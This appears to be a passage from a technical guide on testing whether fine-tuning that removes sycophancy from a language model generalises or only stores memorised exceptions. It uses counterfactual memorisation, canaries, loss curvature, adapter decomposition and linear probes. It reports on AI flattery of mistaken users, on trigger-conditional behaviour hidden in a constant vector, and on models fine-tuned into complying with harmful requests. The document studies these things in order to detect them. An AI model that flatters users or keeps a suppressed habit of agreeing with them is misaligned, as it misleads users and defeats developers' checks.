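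In 200 simulated bookings, however, another language model gave the adapter model an average of 2.54 out of 5 for following the procedure, and the fully fine-tuned model 4.11. A second judge gave both higher scores, 3.64 and 4.32. The adapter model nearly always ended the conversation, but it skipped decisions or left out information it needed. Dennis and colleagues conclude that it had learned the surface of the conversations but not the procedure.

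They attribute this to low rank, but that explanation is less certain. They used one learning rate for all the adapters and trained them for 20 passes, even though the held-out loss at rank 32 was lowest after three. If they scored the final adapters, overtraining could explain part of the gap. The experiment also taught the model a new skill rather than removing an old habit. Even with these caveats, held-out loss is not a safe substitute for reading the replies.

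The same thing could easily happen with sycophancy, because loss averages over every token while the decision to agree or correct may depend on one. Suppose a rewritten reply has 150 tokens and the model gives the token that begins the correction a probability of 5%. That token adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the total loss, or 0.02 per token. An adapter that learned the style of the rewrites could easily reduce the total loss on the other 149 tokens by more than 3.0 and still agree with the user 95% of the time. The loss gap between the two travel models was 0.08 per token, four times as much.

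Held-out loss is still useful for choosing a learning rate, but to measure sycophancy, the developer has to let the model write its own replies and check whether they correct the user.

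## Measuring memorisation one example at a time

Testing on held-out prompts measures how well a correction generalises, but it doesn't identify which trained prompts the model handles only because it saw them. The held-out prompts may also happen to be harder than the trained ones, which would make a general change look narrower than it is. Training several adapters on different parts of the data avoids both problems, because each prompt is in the training data for some adapters and new to others.

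### Counterfactual memorisation

In Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label if it gets the label right after training on the full dataset but would probably get it wrong if that one example were missing. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to text. For an example x,

memorisation(x) = average M(x) over models trained with x − average M(x) over models trained without x

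where M can be any measure of how well a model does on x. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

Removing examples one at a time would take far too much compute. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that doing this for a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs to bring the standard error below 0.1. They instead trained each model on a random subset of the data, so every model contributes to every example's score, either as a model trained with that example or as one trained without it.

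The developer can do the same with 20 adapters. The plan above has 280 training questions in four wordings each. The developer splits the questions at random into two halves, trains one adapter on each half, and repeats this with nine new splits. Exactly ten adapters train on each question. If every adapter answers every training prompt five times, each question gets 200 replies from adapters that trained on it and 200 from adapters that didn't.

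| Question | Corrects the user when trained on it | Corrects the user when it was left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 98% | 40% | 0.58 |
| Boiling point of water | 98% | 93% | 0.05 |

The adapters correct the Sydney mistake largely because they trained on that question. They would correct the mistake about boiling water almost as often if they had trained only on the other rewrites. The 40% correction rate for Sydney still has to be compared with the rate before training. If the original model corrected that user 5% of the time, the other rewrites have taught the adapters something about Sydney too. A score of 0.05, like a high held-out ratio, is evidence only against a stored exception.

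A score can also be low because the adapters never learned the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that the hardest texts had low scores, and even the models trained on those texts predicted them badly. The developer should therefore report both rates as well as their difference.

The scores come from adapters trained on half the data, so they probably overstate memorisation in the main adapter, which has twice as many examples to generalise from. In the linear model above, the score is exactly the share stored separately, 1 − h. With a weak shared feature (a = 0.1, b = 1), this share is 0.09 for 1,000 rewrites and 0.17 for 500. Larger subsets reduce the bias but leave fewer adapters trained without each example. Feldman and Zhang compromised on 70% of the data.

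### Scoring the behaviour as well as the wording

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues defined M as the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly, given all the tokens before them. This measures memory for wording, but a model can memorise wording and still have a general habit of correcting users. The developer therefore needs a second score, in which M is the share of freely written replies that correct the user. The developer can compute both scores from the same 20 adapters.

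| Wording score | Behaviour score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The adapter stored the correction along with its text |
| High | Low, with a high rate of correction on both sides | It memorised the text, but would have corrected the user anyway |
| Low | High | It stored which prompts to correct, without the exact text |
| Low | Low, with a low rate of correction on both sides | It has not learned the correction |

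A developer who looked only at wording would raise a false alarm on the second row and miss the third. The third case may be quite common, because storing exceptions takes very little capacity.

### The spread of scores

Feldman showed that the expected average memorisation score over a training set equals the expected gap between training and test performance. The average therefore gives the developer roughly the same information as a held-out test, but the spread of the scores adds more. An average of 0.20 could mean that all 280 questions score about 0.20, or that 224 score 0.05 and 56 score 0.80. If most of those 56 are medical questions, the correction has generalised everywhere except medicine.

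Both studies found a long tail of high scores. In one news collection, 85% of the articles never scored above 0.2 in 60 passes through the data. Unusual texts, such as tables, mixtures of languages and articles in capital letters, had the highest scores, while articles that followed a common template scored low. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet images scored at least 0.3, and that the high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled ones.

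Twenty adapters are too few to measure this spread question by question. If each adapter treats a question the same way every time, the standard error is about 0.16 for the Sydney score and 0.09 for the score of 0.05, however many replies the developer collects, so the second score is indistinguishable from zero. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues ranked examples using separate sets of models and found that the rankings became consistent only with somewhere between 96 and 192 models. Averaging over 280 questions lowers the standard error to about 0.01 if the errors are mostly independent, so the developer can compare subjects with some confidence.

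The same adapters can also show how one example affects another. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues call this counterfactual influence, and calculate it by comparing how models trained with and without x score on a different prompt, x′. A stored exception about Sydney should strongly influence close rewordings of the Sydney prompt and hardly affect a prompt about flu. In their news data, the pairs with the highest influence were nearly identical articles. Influence was also concentrated in ImageNet. Of the 1,462 test images that Feldman and Zhang found to be strongly affected by at least one memorised training image, 1,298 were strongly affected by only one.

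### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 language models per dataset. Adapters make the method practical. Twenty adapters on half the data take about as much training as ten on all of it, although the developer also has to judge 112,000 replies. Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on the full dataset and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples. Each of the 20 adapters should therefore start from the original model, not from one already trained on all the data.

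A single pair of adapters, trained on complementary halves, already gives an unbiased estimate, as *TRAP* (2026) points out. The estimate is so noisy that it is nearly useless for one question, but averaged over 280 questions, its standard error would be about 0.03 on the same assumptions. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes avoiding the second training run by using the loss on similar unseen strings as the comparison, which works only if the unseen strings are about as difficult. Comparing with the original model takes even less compute, but is misleading here because the original model agreed with all these mistakes. Every correction would therefore look memorised, including those that followed from a general habit.

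Whichever version the developer chooses, they have to leave out all wordings of a question together, for the same reason as when splitting the data into training and test prompts. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that, among news articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Leaving out whole subjects is a stricter test and needs few runs. With five subjects, the developer needs only five adapters to test, for example, whether the model corrects medical mistakes when trained without any medical rewrites.

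Another test takes little compute and needs only the finished adapter. The developer changes one irrelevant detail in a trained prompt, for example by having the user travel to Sydney with a brother instead of a sister, and checks whether the model still gives the corrected response. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, describe exact memorisation as brittle, meaning that a small change to the input sharply raises the loss, though they call this a simplified view. A clear fall in the rate of correction suggests a stored exception. If the rate stays the same, the developer learns little, because a stored exception can easily apply to prompts that differ by one word.

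### Planted markers

A planted marker, or canary, is a random string that the developer adds to the training data and that a model could hardly know from anywhere else. Suppose one rewritten reply ends with the reference code 4821. The developer then ranks all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability that the model gives them in that position. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes the standard measure for this:

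exposure = log₂(number of possible markers) − log₂(rank of the planted marker)

If 4821 ranks first, its exposure is 13.3. If it ranks 5,000th, near the middle, its exposure is 1.0.

It is less clear how often a marker should appear. Repetition greatly increased the recitation of medical records in the experiment by Bossy and colleagues, but *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) reports that duplication does not have its usual effect in LoRA fine-tuning. The developer can test this by planting different markers once, four times and sixteen times. Markers only measure whether the model has memorised text, not whether it has memorised which questions to correct.

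Markers can also mislead, as Li, Fan and Zhuang showed in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (May 2026). They used a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They taught it short biographies of 60 invented authors using a rank-16 adapter, with a distinctive phrase in each biography as a marker, and trained it to restate the biography in its reasoning. They then applied an unlearning method that penalised the phrase only in the answer. Finally, they gave the model the first six words of each phrase and checked whether the complete phrase appeared.

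After the longest unlearning run, the phrase appeared in 60% of answers, down from 100%, but in 83% of the reasoning. To test whether this gap of 23 percentage points was proof of a hidden memory, as an auditor could easily conclude, Li and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence, or with nothing, without changing the weights. They repeated the experiment with a second random seed, where the gap was 18 points.

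| Reasoning before the answer | Phrase in the answer, first seed | Phrase in the answer, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60% | 68% |
| A short neutral sentence | 37% | 100% |
| None | 20% | 98% |

The same weights thus seem to have memorised more or less depending on the text before the answer, and the direction of the effect changes with the seed. In 12 of the 14 cases from the first seed where the phrase appeared only in the reasoning, the answer repeated the six given words and stopped. Training had apparently taught the model to cut its answer short but had never penalised the reasoning. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, the gap was −92 points because the marker that ends the reasoning was usually missing and the scoring software counted everything as the answer. Counting everything as reasoning would have made the gap +92.

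Li and colleagues conclude that the gap neither proves a hidden memory nor rules one out. For the second seed, the model could still complete all of the phrases, but an auditor who looked only at ordinary answers would have made the opposite mistake and concluded that it had forgotten roughly a third of them. The setup was small and artificial, and the unlearning method also damaged the first model's general knowledge. The developer can guard against such errors by testing each marker after several openings and comparing the result with adapters that never saw it. Li and colleagues had no comparison with the wrong author's name or shuffled opening words, so they don't treat the model's high scores at continuing the phrases word by word as evidence of memory.

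### Text that a model has only been penalised for

Some training methods reward the rewritten reply and penalise the old one. A model has to recognise a particular string to give it an unusually low probability, so the penalty can lead the model to store that string. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether a model could later produce penalised text.

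Roger used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 2,560 random passwords of 16 tokens, each token drawn from 26 possibilities. Roger first trained the model to write random passwords after the word "regular", then trained it on pairs that penalised each of the 2,560 passwords 60 times in that position. Finally, while the penalties continued, Roger trained the model to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse". Roger then measured whether it would also write the remaining 5%, which it had only ever been penalised for.

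It did, but only slightly. At the effect's peak during training, the average probability of each token in those passwords was 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. A complete password was then about seven times as likely as a random guess, but still very unlikely. The effect appeared consistently over eight runs but soon faded. It also required using the two prefixes, keeping the share of passwords that were only penalised small, and freezing the second half of the network during the first round of penalties. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, a forum version of the paper, explains that the freezing was needed because, if the model stored the passwords in its last layer, it could suppress them there but not reuse them elsewhere.

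This shows what is possible under favourable conditions, with information that the model could get only from the penalised text. Sycophancy is different because the model already had the habit. A marker in a penalised reply may end up with an abnormally low probability. A code that ranks 9,990th out of 10,000 is as unlikely by chance as one that ranks 11th, but its exposure is close to zero, so the developer should check both ends of the ranking for penalised text.

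### Loss curvature

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire look for memorisation in a model's weights. Their method uses curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised example, some directions are very sharp, because a small change destroys the memory. Their paper, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, explains that these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over many examples, because each affects almost none of the other memories, while directions that many inputs share stay curved.

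The method runs ordinary text through the model and records the activations that enter each weight matrix and the gradients at its output. From these it finds a set of input directions vⱼ and output directions uᵢ, and rewrites the matrix as

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ is the average squared size of the gradients along uᵢ and μⱼ is the average squared size of the activations along vⱼ. In two kinds of feed-forward matrix in three layers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, Merullo and colleagues kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

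The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorised passages exactly, down from 99.9%. On famous quotations not used to choose the settings, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60% for a rival method that trains on a list of texts to forget. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with a source text, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source and 66% to 74% on mathematics. Deleting the weakest directions of a matrix, without measuring curvature, worked almost as well on the 7-billion-parameter model (3.0% and 17.5%), but less well on the quotations in a smaller model.

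In a test closer to the developer's problem, Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the images had random labels, so that it had to memorise those labels as exceptions. After the edit, it gave the memorised label 3.5% of the time, down from 81.6%, and the true label 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%. The classifier had kept the general rule while memorising the exceptions. By analogy, deleting stored corrections from a sycophantic model should make it agree with the user again on trained prompts.

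However, these experiments edited full weight matrices, and the method may not carry over to adapters. Ordinary text rarely contains a mistaken user, so even a fully general correction might show little curvature on it and be deleted. Measuring curvature on conversations with mistaken users might help. The edit also damages factual recall, especially of rare facts, and a model that has lost the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital can't correct a user who gets it wrong. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to remove memories completely and expect that further training could bring them back, and Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature".

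Curvature may also be of little use for measuring memorisation of single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined a related measure, curvature with respect to the input, in image generators. This measure could indicate that a model had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image the training data held, and the paper returns to the counterfactual definition for that question. A developer who wants to try the curvature edit on an adapter could start with the memorisation control, where the stored corrections should disappear if the method works.

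## Separating the change made to every input from the change made to particular inputs

The curvature edit looks for memorised examples in a model's weights. The developer can also examine what an adapter adds to the model's activations on each prompt. If training produced a general habit of correcting users, the adapter could make much the same change on every prompt. A thousand stored exceptions should require changes that differ from prompt to prompt, because the model has to treat the Sydney prompt differently from one it never trained on. Gröger and colleagues built a test on this idea. Their averages support it, but they also found counterexamples in both directions.

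### Splitting what an adapter adds

For one adapted matrix, write ΔW for the product BA, so that the adapter adds ΔW·z to the layer's output for a vector of activations z. Let μ be the average of z over a set of held-out prompts. Since z is the sum of μ and z − μ, and matrix multiplication is linear,

ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The shared part, ΔW·μ, is the same vector for every prompt. The input-specific part, ΔW·(z − μ), changes from prompt to prompt and averages to zero. This is the only way to split the adapter's output into a constant and a remainder that averages to zero, because averaging both sides forces the constant to be ΔW·μ. The average squared lengths, or energies, of the two parts also add up:

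average |ΔW·z|² = |ΔW·μ|² + average |ΔW·(z − μ)|²

For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter adds some multiple of one unit vector on each prompt. If the multiples on four prompts are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, their average is 1 and their average square is 1.005, so the shared part has 99.5% of the energy. If the multiples are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is still 1 but the average square is 4, so the shared part has only 25% of the energy.

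A large shared part doesn't show that the adapter has learned anything general. Gröger and colleagues measured how closely the change to each input's hidden state aligned with the average change, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. On question-answering and classification tasks, trained adapters averaged 0.91 and adapters with random, untrained weights averaged 0.84. On traits and other behaviours, the figures were 0.84 and 0.66. Different prompts probably produce such similar activations that almost any matrix would turn them into similar vectors. The developer therefore has to test how each part affects the model's behaviour.

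### Keeping one part and removing the other

Gröger and colleagues ran two interventions on trained adapters. They replaced everything the adapter added with the shared vector, at every adapted matrix and every position in the text. Separately, they subtracted the shared vector and left the rest. For each intervention they calculated

gain kept = (score after the intervention − original model's score) / (full adapter's score − original model's score)

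They trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models from seven families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and used 26 benchmarks. Seventeen were tasks with correct answers, such as science questions. Four were traits: answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three were transformations of the input, such as repeating its last word. The other two were arbitrary rules that a model could learn only from the training data: a cipher that replaced the first letter of the input, and a lookup table that assigned a word to each first letter.

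| What the adapter learned | Gain kept with only the shared part | Gain kept without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher and lookup table together | 74% | 26% |
| Cipher alone | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table alone | 64% | 19% |

The two columns don't have to add up to 100%, because later layers don't respond to the two parts independently. On the tasks, either part alone can produce most of the gain.

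The results for the transformations are encouraging for the developer. The correct output is different for every input, yet making the same change to every input is nearly enough, because the frozen model can already repeat a word and the change only has to trigger that ability. Similarly, a single change that makes the model more likely to check the user's claim could produce different corrections for the claims about Sydney and antibiotics.

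The gap between traits and arbitrary rules is small. An adapter has to store the cipher, yet the adapter's shared part alone kept 84% of the gain, which is within the 95% interval for the traits (83% to 92%). Removing the shared part left 33% of the gain for both the cipher and the traits. A developer who measured 84% on a single adapter couldn't tell from that figure whether it had learned a trait or an arbitrary rule.

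The figures also depend on how the shared part is calculated. Gröger and colleagues took μ at the last token of the prompt. When they averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, the gain kept on traits fell from 87% to 55%. On the tasks, they also calculated one shared vector for the last token and another for the earlier tokens, and removed each only at the positions it was calculated from. This left 84% of the gain instead of 61%. Averaging over 20 prompts gave almost the same result as averaging over 100.

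Low rank might have forced the adapters to rely on a shared push, so Gröger and colleagues also trained the same matrices without a rank limit. The shared push then accounted for 95% of the energy, compared with about 90% for LoRA. But it kept less of the gain, 69% on traits compared with 87% for LoRA in the same runs, and 54% on the cipher and lookup table compared with 79%. The shared push is therefore not a product of low rank, and its share of the energy is a poor guide to how much the behaviour depends on it.

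### Fine-tuning with a constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, that some adapters act almost like a constant vector added to every input. They studied models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to quite different questions. For example, a model trained to choose risky options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along a single line. A constant vector trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapter on every task where the adapter had generalised.

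*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii et al., 2025) trained such vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The vectors performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning for almost all combinations of model and dataset, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap.

Gröger and colleagues' version, the shift adapter, adds one trained vector per layer to that layer's output at every position of every input. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it has about 43,000 weights, less than 0.5% as many as a rank-8 LoRA adapter. Across the 17 tasks, shift adapters averaged 74.6% accuracy and rank-8 adapters 74.5%, up from 62.0% for the original models.

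Their test for memorisation uses the shift adapter. They count a capacity as already present in the model, rather than memorised from the training items, if a constant vector is enough to bring it out on inputs that were not in the training data. They trained shift adapters on eight examples. On traits, these adapters achieved 59% of the gain they had with 80 examples, measured only on new prompts. On the lookup table, the adapters gave the right word for 28% of prompts whose first letter was in the training data and 0.1% of the others. For a rank-8 LoRA adapter, the figures were 48% and 0%.

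They also averaged three shift adapters trained on separate sets of eight examples. If each adapter had stored its own examples, averaging should have diluted them. On traits, the average kept 59% of the full gain on prompts new to all three, compared with 47% for a single adapter. Part of this advantage could have come from the vector's length, but a single adapter rescaled to the average's length kept only 50%. On the lookup table, the average did slightly worse than a single adapter (7% against 10%).

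### Storage in the shared part

The comparison between trained and new inputs is essential to this test, because a constant vector can also store arbitrary facts. When Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters directly on the cipher and the lookup table, they answered about as well as LoRA adapters. The frozen layers make this possible. To a first approximation, adding a vector b to the activations h changes the output of the later layers by

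J(h)·b

where the matrix J(h) describes how sensitive those layers are to small changes at h. Since J(h) depends on the input, the same b can produce one answer for words beginning with S and another for words beginning with T.

A shift adapter can store only a limited number of table entries. With tables of 100 to 500 entries, the number it answered correctly rose to 216 for a table of 300, then fell to 115 for a table of 500. LoRA adapters could store all 500 entries almost perfectly, but they relied less on the change shared by all inputs when the table was larger. With only that shared change, they kept 76% of their gain on tables of 100 entries and 14% on tables of 500.

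Gröger and colleagues also separated the stored entries from the ability to use them. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table with the same 50 keys, and froze the average in the model. With this average alone, the model invented an entry 98% of the time. They then trained a second constant vector on a new table. With both vectors, the model returned the new table's entries, but with only the second, it produced ordinary text.

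The developer's 280 training questions are close to the number that a constant vector can store. An exception takes less information to store than a table entry, so the limit for exceptions could be higher. Even if a large part of the change is the same for every input, the model could therefore have memorised a dataset of this size.

A change made to every input can also produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector to make a model take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and avoid them otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though they added the same vector to every prompt. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes which earlier words the model attends to, giving the trigger more influence. An adapter that suppresses a behaviour only under certain conditions could therefore be making almost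 the same change to every input.

### General changes that need more than a constant

The opposite error is also possible, because some general changes depend on the input-specific part. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, after 9 billion tokens of pretraining. The full adapters could make the model answer new questions in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but neither part alone could do this for any of the 42. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part alone was enough for 37 to 40.

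The measured figure can also be misleadingly low for a mature model. In Mistral-7B, the shared part kept only 47% of the gain on behaviours, yet a shift adapter trained directly on the same model achieved 97% of LoRA's gain on traits. Mistral-7B was unusually sensitive to weight changes, so the 47% may reflect disruption from the intervention more than the adapter itself.

Whether a constant vector is enough seems to depend on what the original model already represents. Gröger and colleagues gave four models lists of made-up words and six rules for sorting the lists into three classes. Before any fine-tuning, they trained a linear classifier to predict the correct class from each model's activations. It succeeded for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and shift adapters learned those rules. For rules based on the number of letters or vowels, and for random labels, both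 the classifier and the shift adapters stayed near chance on new lists. On the vowel rule, rank-64 LoRA adapters reached 52% and 55% accuracy in two models, where chance was 33%, so they had learned something general that a constant vector could not supply.

A probe could help the developer find out whether the original model represents that a user is mistaken. The training prompts should suit this test, since the model answered each question correctly when the user gave no opinion.

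This evidence comes from adapters that add a behaviour. To train the traits, Gröger and colleagues had the model imitate replies it had given under a system prompt, such as one asking it to talk like a pirate. In another experiment they taught models to flatter the user, but they never trained an adapter to remove an existing trait. An adapter that removes a behaviour has to overcome a habit, ideally only when the user is wrong, so it may rely less than the pirate adapter on the change shared by every input.

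### Compressing the adapter

A general rule should take fewer bits to describe than a thousand exceptions, so compression might also tell them apart. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) stored trained adapters at lower and lower precision, sometimes reducing their rank as well, and measured how much of the improvement on held-out data remained. Their behavioural rate is the smallest file size, in bits per adapter weight, that keeps 90% of the improvement.

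On Mistral-7B, the rate rose as the number of distinct training examples increased from 2,000 to 32,000 with the same amount of training. This fits the idea that more varied content needs more bits. But the rate also depended heavily on the original model. For the same mathematics data, it was 0.41 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on a version of that model specialised for mathematics. In another experiment, David and colleagues generated labels that contained a known amount of arbitrary information, from 4 to 512 bits, and the rate did not simply increase with that amount. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a general rule.

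Checking which effects survive compression of the adapter may be more useful. David and colleagues trained adapters on mathematics problems that had correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning. The strongest directions in the adapter caused most of the harm, while some of the weaker ones helped. Keeping only an adapter's strongest direction therefore does not reliably isolate its useful, general effect.

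Much of the recovery came from making the adapter's effect smaller. David and colleagues could also predict the behavioural rate quite accurately from how far an adapter can be scaled down before it loses 10% of its gain. As an easy substitute for compression, the developer can multiply the adapter by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the corrections on trained prompts survive at a scale where those on new prompts have disappeared, the adapter probably contains some stored exceptions as well as a general change. However, the explanations were corrupted deliberately, and nobody has shown that stored corrections and general ones disappear at different scales.

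### Running the test on a removal adapter

No fixed threshold separates storage from a general change, so the developer should run every intervention on both the main adapter and the memorisation control, which has learned to correct users on a random half of its training questions. The two adapters need the same rank and should cover the same matrices, including the feed-forward ones, where Tan, Du and Feng found the most capacity for storage.

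The developer calculates μ at the last token of about 100 prompts in which the user is mistaken, all from outside the training and test sets. For the main adapter, the gain is the fall in sycophancy. Suppose that on new prompts the original model agrees with 60% of mistaken users, compared with 4% when the full adapter is applied and 12% when only the shared part is applied. The shared part then keeps (60 − 12) / (60 − 4), or 86%, of the gain. If the model agrees with 46% when only the rest of the adapter is applied, that part keeps 25% of the gain.

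The measure for the control is the gap between its correction rates on rewritten and unrewritten training questions, which was 89 points in the rank-16 example above. If the shared part alone gives correction rates of 52% on the rewritten questions and 45% on the unrewritten ones, the gap is 7 points, so 8% of the stored distinction remains.

| Main adapter's gain on new prompts, shared part only | Control's gap, shared part only | Likely explanation |
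|---|---|---|
| Mostly kept | Mostly lost | The main adapter's correction doesn't depend on the kind of storage the control uses |
| Mostly kept | Mostly kept | The shared part can store exceptions at this size, so the result is uninformative |
| Mostly lost | Mostly lost | The correction depends on the input, either through a general rule or through stored cases similar to the new prompts |
| Mostly lost | Mostly kept | The main adapter needs input-specific changes for something other than storage, or the intervention has disrupted the model |

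If the control keeps its gap, the developer can repeat the comparison with 500 or more source questions, where the shared part is less likely to contain all the exceptions. The developer should also test every version on prompts where the user is right, since a disrupted model may stop agreeing because its answers no longer make sense. A comparison with a random vector of the same length as the shared one helps check for this disruption.

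Training a shift adapter on the rewrites provides a stricter test. If it reduces sycophancy on new questions and subjects as much as the LoRA adapter does, a constant shift is enough to produce the general correction. The developer can also repeat the averaging test with the adapters trained on complementary halves of the data. For LoRA, this means averaging the products BA, because averaging A and B separately would give a different matrix. The developer should then compare how the averaged and single adapters behave rather than the angles between their vectors, because Wang and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same task with different random seeds often pointed in quite different directions.

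A clear result in the first row of the table would be good evidence against stored exceptions, but it would fit suppression at least as well as removal. If adding one constant vector per layer can stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users, the model was already able to correct them before training. The mechanism that produced the agreement probably also remains, and a small change in the opposite direction might restore the agreement.

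## Probing whether the model still represents the behaviour

The developer can use a probe to look for traces of the old behaviour that tests on new prompts can't detect. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the user is mistaken, from the activations at one layer.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, the developer runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the model and records the activation vector h at one layer for each, often at the last token. A linear probe computes

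score = w·h + b

where w is a vector with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model itself doesn't change. A cheaper method sets w to the average activation for one label minus the average for the other.

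The usual measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. A probe that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. A high AUC on new prompts shows that the layer contains information that predicts the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the probe detects the property the developer had in mind.

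### The situation, the inclination and the reply

A "sycophancy probe" could read any of three properties, depending on how the developer labels the examples.

| Probe | Examples it has to separate | Where to read the activations | What success after fine-tuning suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Users who are mistaken and users who are right | End of the user's message | The model still detects mistakes |
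| Inclination | Prompts on which the model goes on to agree, and prompts on which it corrects the user | Last token before the reply | The tendency to agree may remain |
| Reply | Written replies that agree, and written replies that correct | Across the reply | The model can still tell the two apart |

A model has to detect that a user is wrong before it can correct them, so a situation probe should work even on a perfectly honest model. A reply probe should too, because a model can detect flattery without producing it. Only the inclination probe provides evidence about whether the behaviour remains.

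*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the first two properties at different token positions in three chat models. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept held-out harmful requests, but the harmfulness reading on those requests hardly changed. The paper reports similar results for the refusal reading, so even an inclination probe can miss a change in behaviour.

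The inclination probe may also be hard to retrain, because a fine-tuned model that never agrees with a mistaken user provides no examples of agreement. The developer can instead label prompts by what the original model did, with the prompts where it agreed as one class and the rejected candidates that it answered honestly as the other. But a probe trained on those labels may only detect which questions were hard. If a system prompt that tells the fine-tuned model to please the user still makes it agree sometimes, those responses are better examples.

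Different kinds of sycophancy may need separate probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes for agreement with false facts and for agreement with opinions, and each had an AUC above 0.90 on the kind it was trained on. The AUC fell by only 0.06 to 0.07 on the other kind in Gemma-3-12B, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A situation probe is more useful before fine-tuning, when it may help predict whether the correction will generalise. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) replaced the answers in 70 sets of known facts with arbitrary words. For example, the answer for every European place became "crab" and for every Asian place "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places, then tested each model on the others. Every model learned its training examples perfectly.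 Accuracy on the rest correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92 across the sets) with how well a linear probe could read the original fact before training. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern with their sorting rules. If a probe can detect mistaken users on geography but not on medicine, the developer might therefore expect more stored exceptions among the medical rewrites, though neither experiment tested the removal of a behaviour.

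### Comparing the original and fine-tuned models

The developer trains the probe on the original model and applies it, with the same w and b, to the same layer of the fine-tuned model. They then train a fresh probe on the fine-tuned model. The developer needs to test both probes on questions from the adapter's training data and on questions outside it, leaving out any used to train the probe being tested.

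Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made this comparison with a situation probe for harmful requests. He took a probe from each of four base models and tested it on two successors of that model, one trained on another model's reasoning and one trained for chat. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor. The old probe's AUC still changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set, and new probes trained on the successors beat it by at most 0.033.

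A rotation can do so little damage because moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the score. If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of their separation after a rotation by θ, or 82% at 35°. On the models trained on another model's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98%. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

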